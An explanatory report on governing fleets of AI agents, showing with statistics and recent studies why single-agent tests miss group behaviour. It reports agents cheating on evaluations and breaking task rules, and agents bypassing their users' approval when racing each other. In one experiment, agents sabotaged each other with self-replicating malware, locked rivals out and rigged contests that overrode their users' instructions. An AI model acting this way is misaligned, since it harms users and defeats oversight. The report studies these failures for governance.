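# Governing a fleet of AI agents, and why measuring single agents is not enough

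## What is a fleet of AI agents, and what do tests of one agent measure?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It plans a step, acts through a tool such as a web browser or a command line, observes the result and continues. The model produces text, and the software around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions and feeds the results back to the model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by the Australian government, defines agents by this loop, so a system that answers a question and stops does not count as one.

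A company that has set up a coding agent can run one copy of it or a thousand. Each copy has its own task and its own record of what it has read and done so far, so Reid and colleagues count each one as a separate agent.

A fleet is a population of AI agents that share resources, information or an environment, whether or not one organisation runs them all. To govern a fleet is to set the conditions under which the whole population works, such as how much computing power each agent gets, what it can see and who can stop it. "Fleet" is a deliberately looser term than "society", which *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) reserves for large populations of autonomous agents that pursue their own objectives under common rules. A fleet can also be a group that this definition excludes, such as a planner, an executor and a reviewer that serve the single goal of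 writing one program, or agents that operate on the open internet without common rules.

Some fleets are already large. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, covers the agents at work inside the company. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform; Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* puts the number at over 30,000. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) counts hours instead of agents. By August, agents worked six hours interactively with staff for every hour the employees themselves worked, and even a non-technical employee would have needed half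 the working week to read everything their agents wrote.

The commercial counterpart is Claude Code, the coding agent that Anthropic sells. Its size is harder to determine. Anthropic analysed a sample of about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, but this is not a count of agents running at once. In the same analysis, average use was 20 hours a week. If all 235,000 people used it that much, spread evenly around the clock, about 28,000 sessions would be open at any moment. This is a rough estimate and covers only the people in the sample. Most of the customers don't know one another, and few would think of themselves as running part of a fleet, but their agents use the same provider's computing capacity and the same family of models.

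Agents can affect one another even if no designer connected them. When two agents need the same graphics chips, one delays the other, even if neither has any record of the other. One wrong entry in a database can mislead every agent that reads it. In a shared codebase, one agent may rewrite a function while another is building on the old version. Reid and colleagues, who consulted Australian and other firms in mid-2026, found that few organisations deliberately link their agents, and that when agents do interact, it is often through a shared document, calendar or codebase.

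Messages are the most visible channel. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 Anthropic experiment in which nine agents worked in parallel on a safety research problem and posted their findings to a common forum. Over a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing, the agents recovered 97% of the performance gap in the problem, while two human researchers recovered 23% in a week. The comparison doesn't isolate the forum's contribution, since the agents also worked far more hours than the researchers.

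Two copies of the same underlying model can make the same mistake on the same day without any channel between them, such as messages or a shared file, because the same training produced both.

Authority over the agents also varies. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the least common governance that binds any two interacting agents. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and can impose rules on all of them. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment under rules they have agreed to. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority.

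### Testing one agent at a time

A single-agent measurement is any test that scores one agent at a time, whether for its capability, reliability or tendency to misbehave. Most of the numbers published with a new model come from such tests.

ARC-AGI-3 is a capability benchmark of abstract, game-like environments, designed to measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral harness and 99.9% with a harness adapted to the provider. The 37-point gap shows that even a single-agent score depends on the harness as well as the model. The benchmark's organisers also point out that the environments are closed and deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same position always has the same effect. For any one agent, that stops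 being true once a second agent can act in the same environment. The score doesn't measure how ten copies of Astra would perform in one environment.

A model's task time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a chosen success rate, such as 80%. According to Understanding AI, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, hired programmers and timed them on a set of tasks. One of these, speeding up a Python tool for testing stock trades, took about eight hours. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, close to the limit of what METR's tasks could then measure, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

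*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has since extended METR's tests. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new tasks are longer and more open-ended. In one of them, models had to design evaluations for METR's own researchers, who judged none of the results useful. The need for judgment makes the tests more like real work in one respect, but a horizon still describes a model working alone. In the Python example, nobody else is editing the tool or waiting for the same chips, and a figure of 16 hours does not measure how often five such agents would overwrite one another's changes.

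A capability test also doesn't establish how a model behaves. When METR (2026) examined Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, it ran five capability tasks and stated that it had not tried to assess whether the model has particular alignment properties (roughly, whether it pursues what its developers intend). Other tests count misbehaviour. GDPx, a benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis published in November 2026, includes 200 cybersecurity trials, and models broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of them (98%), according to the Turkish technology site Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. This figure is crude even as a measure of rule-breaking, because it pools several models and counts small and large breaches alike. It also doesn't show whether the models broke the same rule in the same way, or whether an agent would break more or fewer rules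 alongside others that were breaking them.

Capability is hard to measure separately from misbehaviour. METR (2026) found that its time horizon estimate for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, meaning exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. Methods for measuring a single agent are therefore still unsettled, even before fleets add complications.

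### From one agent to many

A fleet-level measure is a quantity defined only for the group, such as the total work that a fleet completes or how often its agents overload a shared machine. Whether a measure is fleet-level depends on what it measures, not on how many agents were observed. For example, Mint reports that in August 2026 Anthropic's monitor analysed more than a billion decisions by the company's internal agents and blocked one in 47,000. That comes to over 21,000 blocks in the month, though a block is not a confirmed case of misbehaviour. Despite the size of the fleet, this rate describes only how often the monitor blocks a typical decision. It would be the same whether the blocks were spread evenly over August or all happened within a single hour, although the two cases would be very different for whoever has to respond.

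Knowing how often each agent fails is not enough to answer a fleet-level question, such as how often many agents fail together. Two coins can illustrate this. Each coin stands for an agent, and tails means that the agent fails. The coins can be tossed separately, glued together so that they always land alike, or rigged so that they always land on opposite sides.

| Pair of coins | Chance of tails, each coin | Chance that both land tails | Correlation | Entropy of the pair | Mutual information |
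|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tossed separately | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Glued to land alike | 1/2 | 1/2 | +1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Rigged to land opposite | 1/2 | 0 | −1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Someone who watched only one coin would see tails half the time in every row. The chance of tails is the individual probability, which a single-agent measurement estimates. The joint pattern is the probability of each combination (both heads, both tails, one of each), and it differs from row to row.

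Correlation summarises part of that pattern in one number. For two coins that each land tails with probability p, it equals the chance that both land tails, minus p², divided by p(1 − p). The term p² is the chance that both would land tails if the coins were independent, so independent coins have a correlation of zero. The correlation rises to +1 when the coins always agree and, for fair coins, falls to −1 when they always disagree. For agents, correlation is the degree to which they make the same choices or errors at the same time.

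Real models are somewhere in between. Kim and colleagues evaluated over 350 language models and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If a question had three equally tempting wrong answers, two models that erred independently would give the same wrong answer a third of the time.

Small correlations matter more as the group grows. Toss 100 fair coins, one for each agent, and let heads now mean that the agent asks for a shared machine that can serve 60 at once. On average 50 agents ask, whatever the correlation. If the coins are independent, the number of heads has a standard deviation of 5, and more than 60 agents ask less than 2% of the time. If the coins always land alike, either every agent asks or none does, and the machine is overloaded half the time. In general, the variance of the number of heads is N p(1 − p) ×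 [1 + (N − 1)ρ], where N is the number of coins, p is now the chance of heads, and ρ is the correlation between any two coins. With ρ at only 0.1, two coins land alike 55% of the time instead of 50%, which an observer of one pair could easily miss, but the standard deviation for all 100 coins rises from 5 to about 16.5.

Entropy measures uncertainty. It is the sum of each outcome's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits because its result is easier to predict, and a two-headed coin has none. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat; 1 bit is about 0.69 nats.) Two separate fair coins have 2 bits in total. The glued pair has 1 bit, because seeing the first coin reveals the second.

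Mutual information is that saving, the entropy of one thing minus the entropy that remains after seeing another. It doesn't distinguish positive from negative correlation, because a coin that always lands the opposite way from another predicts it as well as one that always lands the same way. The glued and rigged pairs in the table therefore both have 1 bit, although their correlations are opposite.

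The same quantity can measure how much information an observation carries about the state of the world. Suppose a fair coin lies under a cup, and an observer peeks and reports the correct side nine times in ten. The report cuts the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47, so it carries 0.53 bits of information about the coin. Suppose a second observer is also right nine times in ten. If the second only repeats what the first said, the two reports together still carry 0.53 bits. If the second looks separately and makes independent mistakes, they carry about 0.74 bits. Each observer, tested alone, has the same accuracy in both cases.

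## Why can single-agent results not simply be added up?

Single-agent results can be added up to find an average, because expected values always add. The 100 agents in the coin example therefore make 50 requests on average, however correlated they are. But an average is not enough when there is a limit. Suppose the machine can serve 60 agents at once, and 20 agents ask in one hour and 80 in the next. The average is 50, which is under the limit, but the machine turns away 20 agents in the second hour because the 40 places left empty in the first hour can't be carried over.

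How often this happens depends on how much total demand varies around its average, which we can calculate with the variance formula from the coin example. The derivation is short and shows which part of the formula we can get from testing one agent.

Let Xᵢ be 1 if agent i asks for the machine and 0 if it doesn't, and let each agent ask with probability p. Because Xᵢ is always 0 or 1, it equals its own square, so its variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). Total demand D is the sum of all N of these. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances, one for each ordered pair of different agents. There are N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, and each covariance is the pair's correlation times p(1 − p). If every pair has correlation ρ, then

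Var(D) = N p(1 − p) + N(N − 1) ρ p(1 − p) = N p(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

Testing one agent, however many times, gives an estimate of p but not of ρ, the correlation between pairs of agents. Even a small correlation has a large effect because a fleet of 100 agents has 9,900 ordered pairs.

In the coin example, a correlation of 0.1 more than tripled the standard deviation of demand, even though each agent still asked exactly half the time. The effect on overload is larger still. Overload means at least 61 requests, so the cut-off in a normal approximation is 60.5. That is 2.1 standard deviations above the average for independent agents but only 0.64 at ρ = 0.1, so overload rises from about 2% of the time to about 26%.

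If agents' requests are correlated, expanding the fleet and its capacity in proportion doesn't make overload less likely. With 10,000 independent agents and a capacity of 6,000, overload would almost never happen, because the share of agents that ask gets closer to one half as the fleet grows. But with a correlation of ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation of that share never falls below √(ρp(1 − p)), about 16 percentage points, and the chance of overload stays at 26%.

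Even p and ρ together don't determine how often overload occurs. A fleet's agents might choose independently nine hours out of ten and all copy the same coin toss in the tenth. The correlation between any two agents is again 0.1 and the variance of demand is the same, but overload occurs only about 6.6% of the time. Most of these overloads happen because all 100 agents ask at once, which leaves 40 unserved. The 26% figure suits a fleet whose demand varies smoothly, but it would mislead the operator of a fleet whose agents usually choose independently and occasionally all make the same choice.

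### Two servers and a late status report

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) measured this kind of loss with real language models. In the simulation, 16 agents each have one job to finish. In each of four rounds, an agent can send its job to server A or server B, or wait. Server B handles two jobs per round throughout. Server A is down for the first two rounds and handles six per round from the third. If too many agents choose a server, a lottery determines which jobs it takes, and the other agents can try again in the next round.

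All agents read the same status report, which is two rounds out of date, so it still lists A as down in the third and fourth rounds. The agents cannot communicate, and each is told to complete its own job, with no goal for the group. A scheduler with perfect knowledge could finish all 16 jobs, while a fleet that used only B would finish eight.

To do well, the fleet has to discover that server A works again, act on this, and spread its requests across both servers. Ezaki and colleagues separated these stages by having ordinary code play the opening rounds, so that every group they compared started from the same history.

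In the discovery test, the code sent every unfinished job to B for two rounds, then let the 12 remaining agents choose freely. With only the basic instructions, or with a reminder that the report might be out of date, the two models tested (OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5) never tried A in 1,152 decisions. Another version added a 69-word note saying that A might start out unavailable, could recover once and would then stay up. The note didn't say when A would recover or suggest trying it. With this note and a status report with additions such as a separate time stamp for each server, Haiku chose A in 99% of decisions and Luna in 58%. With a more compact report of the same capacities, both chose A in less than 2% of decisions.

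Haiku's agents found the recovered server far more reliably than Luna's, so a test that scored agents one at a time would rank them much higher. But nearly all of them went there at once, leaving B empty in 11 of 12 groups. They completed an average of 6.1 of the eight jobs possible in that round, against 7.5 for Luna's agents. Ezaki and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than their planned tests, but the later results are consistent with it.

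The second stage tested how agents used a discovery. In the third round, the code sent one agent to A, where it succeeded. Nine agents remained for the last round, and only some groups saw a record of the success. Among agents that had the 69-word note, the record raised the share choosing A by 68.5 percentage points for Luna and 75 for Haiku. Among Haiku agents that had only the reminder, it raised the share of requests going to A from 0% to 100%. Judged individually, these agents had responded sensibly to correct and useful evidence.

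### The last round

What remained was distribution. Nine jobs were left, A could take six and B could take two. If m agents ask for A and b ask for B, the number of jobs completed in the round is

C(m, b) = min(m, 6) + min(b, 2).

If the agents coordinate, they can finish at most eight of the nine jobs by the deadline. To do that, they must send at least six requests to A and at least two to B, so a split of seven and two or six and three works. If every agent picks A, the group finishes only six jobs and B goes unused.

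Between these lies the best result that the agents can expect without coordination. All nine have read the same prompt and none can see another's choice, so the most favourable assumption is that each picks A independently with the same well-chosen probability p. Expected completions are then

E[C] = Σ P(m) × [min(m, 6) + min(9 − m, 2)], summed over m from 0 to 9,

where P(m) is the binomial probability that exactly m of the nine agents pick A. The sum peaks at 7.40 jobs, when p is about 0.74. It cannot reach eight because chance moves the split around. Even at the best p, the group sends exactly six or seven requests to A only about 54% of the time.

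When eight agents choose A, a ninth request there succeeds two times in three, whereas a request to B is certain to succeed. Judged on its own, an agent that joins the others at A is making an avoidable mistake. But if all nine were advised to switch to B and did, completions would fall from six to two. Grading agents one by one does not grade the group, because advice that is right for any one agent can reduce what the nine complete together.

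Ezaki and colleagues ran the last round with five models, adding GPT-6.1 Sol from OpenAI, Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from Google. Each model played in 24 groups of nine, making 216 decisions per condition. After seeing the success record, no model reached an average of 7.40 finished jobs per group. Four models sent nearly every request to server A. Haiku and Sol chose it in all 216 decisions, Luna in 215, and Opus in 212, refusing to answer in the other four. Luna's groups finished 6.04 jobs on average, and those of the other three finished exactly six. Gemini sent too many requests to the smaller server, 147 of 216, and its groups finished an average of 4.88 jobs. Sol and Opus both ran with medium reasoning effort, so more thinking per agent did not solve the problem.

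Completions were also below 7.40 in every model without the record, and in Sol they were far lower, at 2.12, so the record didn't create the loss. It mainly changed where the agents crowded.

### The same prompts in different groups

In the study's most telling experiment, Ezaki and colleagues drew 24 random numbers between 0 and 1 and added one to each agent's prompt, without explaining what it was for. In the common arrangement, all nine agents in a group saw the same number, while in the individual arrangement each agent in a group saw a different one. Each number went to nine agents in both arrangements, so the two used the same 216 prompts and differed only in how the agents were grouped. In a third condition, the agents saw no number.

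| Model | Jobs completed, no number | Jobs completed, common number | Jobs completed, different numbers | Requests to A, common number | Requests to A, different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 | 160 of 216 | 158 of 216 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 | 142 of 216 | 144 of 216 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 | 216 of 216 | 212 of 216 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 216 of 216 | 216 of 216 |

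A tester who scored Sol's agents one at a time would see the same prompts and nearly the same answers under both arrangements. The agents chose A 74% of the time with common numbers and 73% with different ones. This is almost exactly the best rate for independent agents, so a forecast from the choice rate alone would be about 7.40 jobs in both cases. The groups with different numbers came close to that forecast, but the groups with a common number completed 2.12 fewer jobs than the groups with different numbers (95% interval 1.50 to 2.79).

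The counts per group explain the gap. With a common number, 17 of Sol's 24 groups sent every request to A and finished six jobs each. The other seven sent at most two requests to A and finished two to four jobs each. Applying the variance formula to these counts gives a correlation of 0.8 to 0.9 among agents in the same group. With different numbers, only one group was unanimous, and nine groups finished all eight jobs.

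An earlier test with Sol suggests how the number had this effect. Sol's agents never chose B when their number was below 0.7 (150 decisions), but chose it in 44 of 66 decisions when the number was higher. Different numbers therefore split a group between the two servers, while a single high number shared by all the agents could send the whole group to B, the small server. The numbers carried no information about the servers (their mutual information with the state of the world was zero) and were useful only because they differed between agents.

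Not every model responded to the regrouping. Haiku chose A in all 648 decisions. Luna's small gain came from four requests to B and was not statistically significant. Ezaki and colleagues did not run Opus in this test. In an earlier test, where they gave each Opus agent its own number, Opus refused 72 of 216 requests and the groups completed 5.71 jobs. They counted refusals as waiting, so that figure reflects the refusals as much as the way Opus distributes work.

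The experiment used one set of 24 numbers, one arrangement of them and one simulated task, so it doesn't establish how large such losses are in working fleets. But one clear counterexample is enough to establish the narrower claim that individual choice rates don't determine the group's result, and Sol and Gemini each provide one.

Information given to every agent alike did much less to spread the requests. Telling agents that nine were still competing left Haiku unanimous, and shifted Luna towards A with one layout of the status report and away from it with the other. A rule that sent numbers below 0.22 to B and all others to A worked better. Sol and Haiku followed it exactly and completed 7.46 jobs, still short of eight because the number of agents with low draws varied from group to group. A looser rule, which sent low draws to B and left the rest free to choose, cut Luna's completions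 from 6.25 to 5.25, since many of the free agents went to B as well. (Putting a price on the two servers is a different approach, and belongs with the allocation methods discussed later.)

Shared information can even make agents move back and forth between options together. In a version without any failure, 16 Luna agents saw how many requests each server had received in the previous round. In all 12 groups, all 16 agents went to A, the ten rejected ones then moved to B, and the remaining eight moved back to A. These groups needed four rounds to finish work that the two servers together could have cleared in two. Without the counts, groups finished sooner. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), by the same three researchers, found something similar on simulated roads. Every agent received a warning about how other drivers might react, so the agents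 anticipated one another in the same way and the congestion persisted. The effect varied by model, and choices froze completely in two of the configurations tested, but not in two other model families or in the main model with its reasoning switched on.

### When a crowd costs nothing

A unanimous group isn't always a wasteful one. Ezaki and colleagues give a formula for the number of completable jobs that go unfinished if every agent picks A:

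G = min{n, h(a + b)} − min{n, ha}.

Here n is the number of jobs left, a and b are the capacities of A and B, and h is the number of rounds left. The first term is what both servers could finish together, and the second is what A could finish alone. If B has any capacity, G is zero exactly when ha is at least n, meaning A can process all the jobs before they expire. The formula was tested in four settings, with the success record shown and no numbers in the prompts.

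| Setting | n | a | b | h | Predicted loss | Loss, Haiku | Loss, Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original last round | 9 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.96 |
| Smaller server A | 9 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| Fewer jobs | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One extra round | 9 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Haiku's agents picked A every time in all four settings. This wasted two jobs in two of the settings and none in the others, depending on the load, the capacity and the time left, so Haiku's behaviour can't be judged without knowing them. Luna deviated from the formula with the smaller server because about one request in eleven didn't go to A. In that setting the success record also did harm, although everything in it was true. It raised the share of Luna's requests going to A from 36% to 91% and lowered completions from 4.71 to 3.75.

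### Would a richer test of one agent be enough?

Lee and colleagues argue that collective behaviour cannot be reliably inferred from individual agents alone. A defender of single-agent testing could reply that the rate of choosing A is a poor test, and that a good one would record how an agent responds to each input it might receive. The two-server study by Ezaki and colleagues largely supports this reply. They took 72 last-round conditions in which all agents in a group had read the same prompt. For each condition, they estimated the probabilities of choosing A, choosing B and waiting from 11 groups, then predicted how many jobs the twelfth would complete if its agents chose independently. In 38 conditions the choices never varied, so the prediction could hardly fail. In the other 34, the predicted and observed averages differed by 0.056 jobs on average, and always by less than 0.3. Explaining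 the mean loss required no effect that appears only in groups, though the check covered average completions and not the full pattern of choices.

The prediction relied on the number of agents, the capacity of each server and the fact that all the agents had read the same prompt, none of which a test of a single agent contains. Similarly, in the regrouping test, a forecaster with a full record of how Sol responds to each number should be able to predict both arrangements, but only if they also know which agents share a number. So the reply succeeds only by combining the test of the agent with a description of the fleet.

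*Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) examines how well this works in advance. Groups of four agents tried to get one third of the group to participate in a task. The loss was (f − 1/3)², where f is the fraction that participated. Independent agents that each participate with probability 1/3 would have an expected loss of 0.056. Single-agent tests had shown that GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash often read a random identifier in the prompt as a number and participated if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range.

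When each agent had its own identifier, losses were 0.041 for Sol and 0.047 for Gemini. When four agents shared one identifier, average participation stayed close to a third, but all four made the same choice in 91% of the Sol groups and 88% of the Gemini groups, and losses rose to 0.21 and 0.19. The researchers had predicted losses of 0.20 and 0.19 beforehand from the single-agent results, so their method was accurate to within about 0.01 here.

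The prediction failed when the identifiers were 1, 2, 3 and 4. If agents treated these like the long identifiers, they would count as very small, so the researchers predicted that nearly every agent would participate, with losses of 0.37 for Sol and 0.34 for Gemini. The actual losses were 0.075 and 0.043. Sol's agents numbered 1, 2, 3 and 4 participated in 92%, 2%, 100% and 34% of groups, respectively. The profile measured on long identifiers did not carry over to short ones, although the change would look trivial to a person.

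The way an input is presented can matter as much as its content. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents placed on a circle read a description of one another's positions and chose whether to move. Every GPT population aligned when given numerical summaries, but none did when given histograms. Claude populations showed the reverse at the stronger of the two interaction settings. A profile of each model would therefore have to cover how it responds to the format the fleet's software uses to present information.

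In the studies so far, the experimenters supplied the agents' inputs. When a fleet interacts over time, the agents produce one another's inputs, and the number of agents itself matters. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studies a game in which randomly paired agents each pick one of two words and score if they match. Each agent remembers its last few encounters. The researchers measured how likely a model was to pick each word after every possible memory, then used these probabilities to simulate whole populations. These measurements are about as detailed as a single-agent test can get, and the simulations closely matched runs with the actual models.

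An agent's first choice was still a poor guide to the results. Four models had nearly identical individual tendencies when choosing between "her" and "his", but populations of two models settled on "her" and populations of the other two on "his". For another pair, populations of Meta's Llama 3.1 settled on the word that a single agent initially disfavoured, but only with six or more agents. In general, larger populations had more predictable outcomes. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to roughly 10,000, depending on the model and the words, so a trial with a small group doesn't necessarily show how a large fleet will behave either.

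Flint and colleagues could list every possible memory because their agents chose between two words and remembered only a few encounters. Nobody can do this for a coding agent that has spent hours reading files and messages, many of them written by other agents. A practical profile will cover only a sample of inputs, and the counter identifiers show how wrong it can be about inputs outside that sample.

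A measured probability can also change over time. In the two-server study, Luna agents given the same prompt, without the success record, sent 27%, 51%, 41% and 52% of their requests to A in four rounds of data collection within a fortnight in October 2026. The effect of the record on Luna's completions therefore varied too, from a gain of 1.83 jobs to a loss of 0.25. To predict a fleet's behaviour from tests of its members, an operator would have to repeat those tests regularly on the inputs in current use and keep track of which agents see the same information.

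## Which safety properties fail to carry over to groups?

Developers mostly test agents for safety one at a time, as they do for performance. For some properties this is enough. If no agent in a fleet can reach the internet, the fleet can't reach it either. Other properties can hold for each agent but not for the group. If two agents each know half of a password, neither can open the account alone, but together they can. Researchers have begun to check the properties developers rely on most, including whether agents accept correction and behave ethically, and what they are able to do.

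### Willingness to be corrected

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In the off-switch game, the standard formal model of corrigibility, an agent is considering an action that may be good or bad for its user. It can act at once, or it can ask the user, who knows which it is and can stop it. Suppose the action is worth 10 to the user with probability p and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. Asking is worth 10p, because the user allows the good action and blocks the bad one. Asking is better whenever p is below 1, so an agent whose only goal is to serve its user will defer as long as it has any doubt.

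Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, extended the model to several agents and showed that individually corrigible agents can become collectively incorrigible once they respond to one another strategically. This can happen in a race, as in the following invented example. Two agents serving different users are considering an opportunity that only one of them can take. The user whose agent takes it gains 10 with probability 0.8 and otherwise loses 10. An agent that acts at once gets the opportunity ahead of one that stops to ask for approval. If both act at once, or both ask and get approval, chance decides which of them gets it. The table gives the expected value to one agent's user.

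| | The other agent asks | The other agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| This agent asks | 4 | 0 |
| This agent acts | 6 | 3 |

Acting without asking is better whatever the other agent does, so both agents do it, and each user can expect 3 instead of the 4 they could expect if both asked. Neither agent's goal has changed, and either would have asked if it had been alone.

The race also lowers the confidence at which an agent stops deferring. Alone, an agent that is 99% sure still asks. Against a rival that asks, acting is worth 20p − 10 and asking is worth 5p, so the agent acts without asking once its confidence p exceeds two thirds. If p is between one half and two thirds, each agent asks if it expects the other to ask, and acts if it expects the other to act. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) studies such beliefs in two-player games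 where an agent can always ask a human for supervision. It derives what an agent facing an adversary must believe about the game, and about the human's rationality, to remain corrigible.

These results concern idealised agents that calculate expected values, so they show that corrigibility can fail in a group, but not how often it does with language models. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model had four hours to translate a program, but each had instructions to use a different programming language. They shared a codebase, and none knew at first that the others existed.

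Every model tested soon treated other agents' edits as deliberate obstruction. The agents sabotaged one another's work while protecting their own, and some wrote self-replicating malware to do it. In a single-agent test, the same instruction is an ordinary programming task, with no rival to sabotage.

How the conflict ended depended on the model. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The 98% covers only how episodes ended, and in some Mythos 5 episodes one agent locked the others out before reversing the lockout.

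In many of the episodes that ended well, the agents removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they instead held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program, and the losers abandoned their instructions. One agent's reasoning shows that it looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language. The contests stopped the sabotage, but the agents had made a decision that their users should have made.

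### Ethical conduct

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents working together catch one another's lapses. They gave the same tasks to a single agent and to an organisation of agents built on the same model. In ten tasks, a consultancy of agents advised a client on a problem such as increasing a bank's profits. They based each of these cases on conduct that a US federal agency had penalised. In the other two tasks, a software team of agents built a news recommender, where misinformation attracted more views, and a system to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where treatment cost money.

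With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations scored higher than single agents on the business goals but lower on ethics, which for the consultancy meant following Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from organisations gave the organisations an average ethics score of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, and single agents 0.72. An automated grader gave them 0.42 and 0.85, a somewhat wider gap.

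Part of the gap came from single agents refusing more tasks, since a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. When Shen and colleagues excluded refusals, about 78% of the gap remained. They also asked the single agent to simulate a discussion among consultants, so the comparison wasn't simply between a long deliberation and a quick answer.

Their transcripts suggest two causes. First, a manager agent split up the work, and agents with narrow assignments, such as financial projections, often contributed without considering the ethics of the whole plan. Single agents saw the whole problem and always discussed its ethics. Second, when an agent in an organisation did object, the others often ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it, so the final proposal came mostly from agents that had not objected. Adding reviewers did not reliably help. In one software run, a reviewing agent approved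 a plan that maximised misinformation, although it had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

However, the gap varies with the model used. It nearly disappeared in two of the three settings when the researchers repeated the tests with a newer model, Opus 4.5. In this table, the gap is the organisation's ethics score minus the single agent's.

| Setting | Gap, Opus 4.1 | Gap, Opus 4.5 | Change in single agent's score | Change in organisation's score |
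|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.066 | +0.504 |
| News recommender | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.213 | +0.213 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.024 | +0.171 |

The last two columns matter most for anyone who relies on single-agent tests. In the consultancy, replacing the model improved the organisations by half the scale, but a single-agent test would have shown almost no change. In the recommender task, the single agents improved clearly and the organisations improved just as much, so the gap between them did not change. Across the three settings, the change in the single-agent score matched the organisations' improvement in one and greatly understated it in the other two.

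Claude Sonnet 4 had a gap about as large as Opus 4.1's, but Shen and colleagues found no general gap with two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even as a single agent. GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, and its organisations were less effective than single agents. All the models in the study are now old, and given the result for Opus 4.5, it is unsafe to assume either that current models have the same gap or that they don't.

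### Capability

Developers choose a model's safeguards partly based on what it can do, so it matters whether a group can do more than its members. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents shared a forum, reviewed one another's findings and chose where to search. For comparison, independent agents each examined an assigned part of the code.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. But the group also processed 27 million tokens (word fragments), compared with 6.5 million for the independent agents, and about half of the flaws it found were outside the core code that the independent agents had been told to search. Counting only flaws in the core code, the group used roughly 200,000 tokens per flaw and the independent agents roughly 310,000, which Anthropic considers comparable. Working as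 a group therefore did not make the agents much more efficient here. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so an operator might still want to use both.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson doubts that this result extends to real attacks. He argues that independent agents can each find a flaw within one piece of code, but an attacker may gain from acting in many places before defenders respond, or from combining what different agents know. Anderson works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which promotes research on such problems, but his distinction between separable and connected work is consistent with other experiments.

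When agents' work is connected, a group can also do much worse than one agent. In another of Anthropic's tests, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and each agent also knew something the others didn't. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. For most models, groups chose correctly after discussion in only 17% to 36% of 400 episodes, worse than random guessing, because the agents converged on the facts they already shared. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time.

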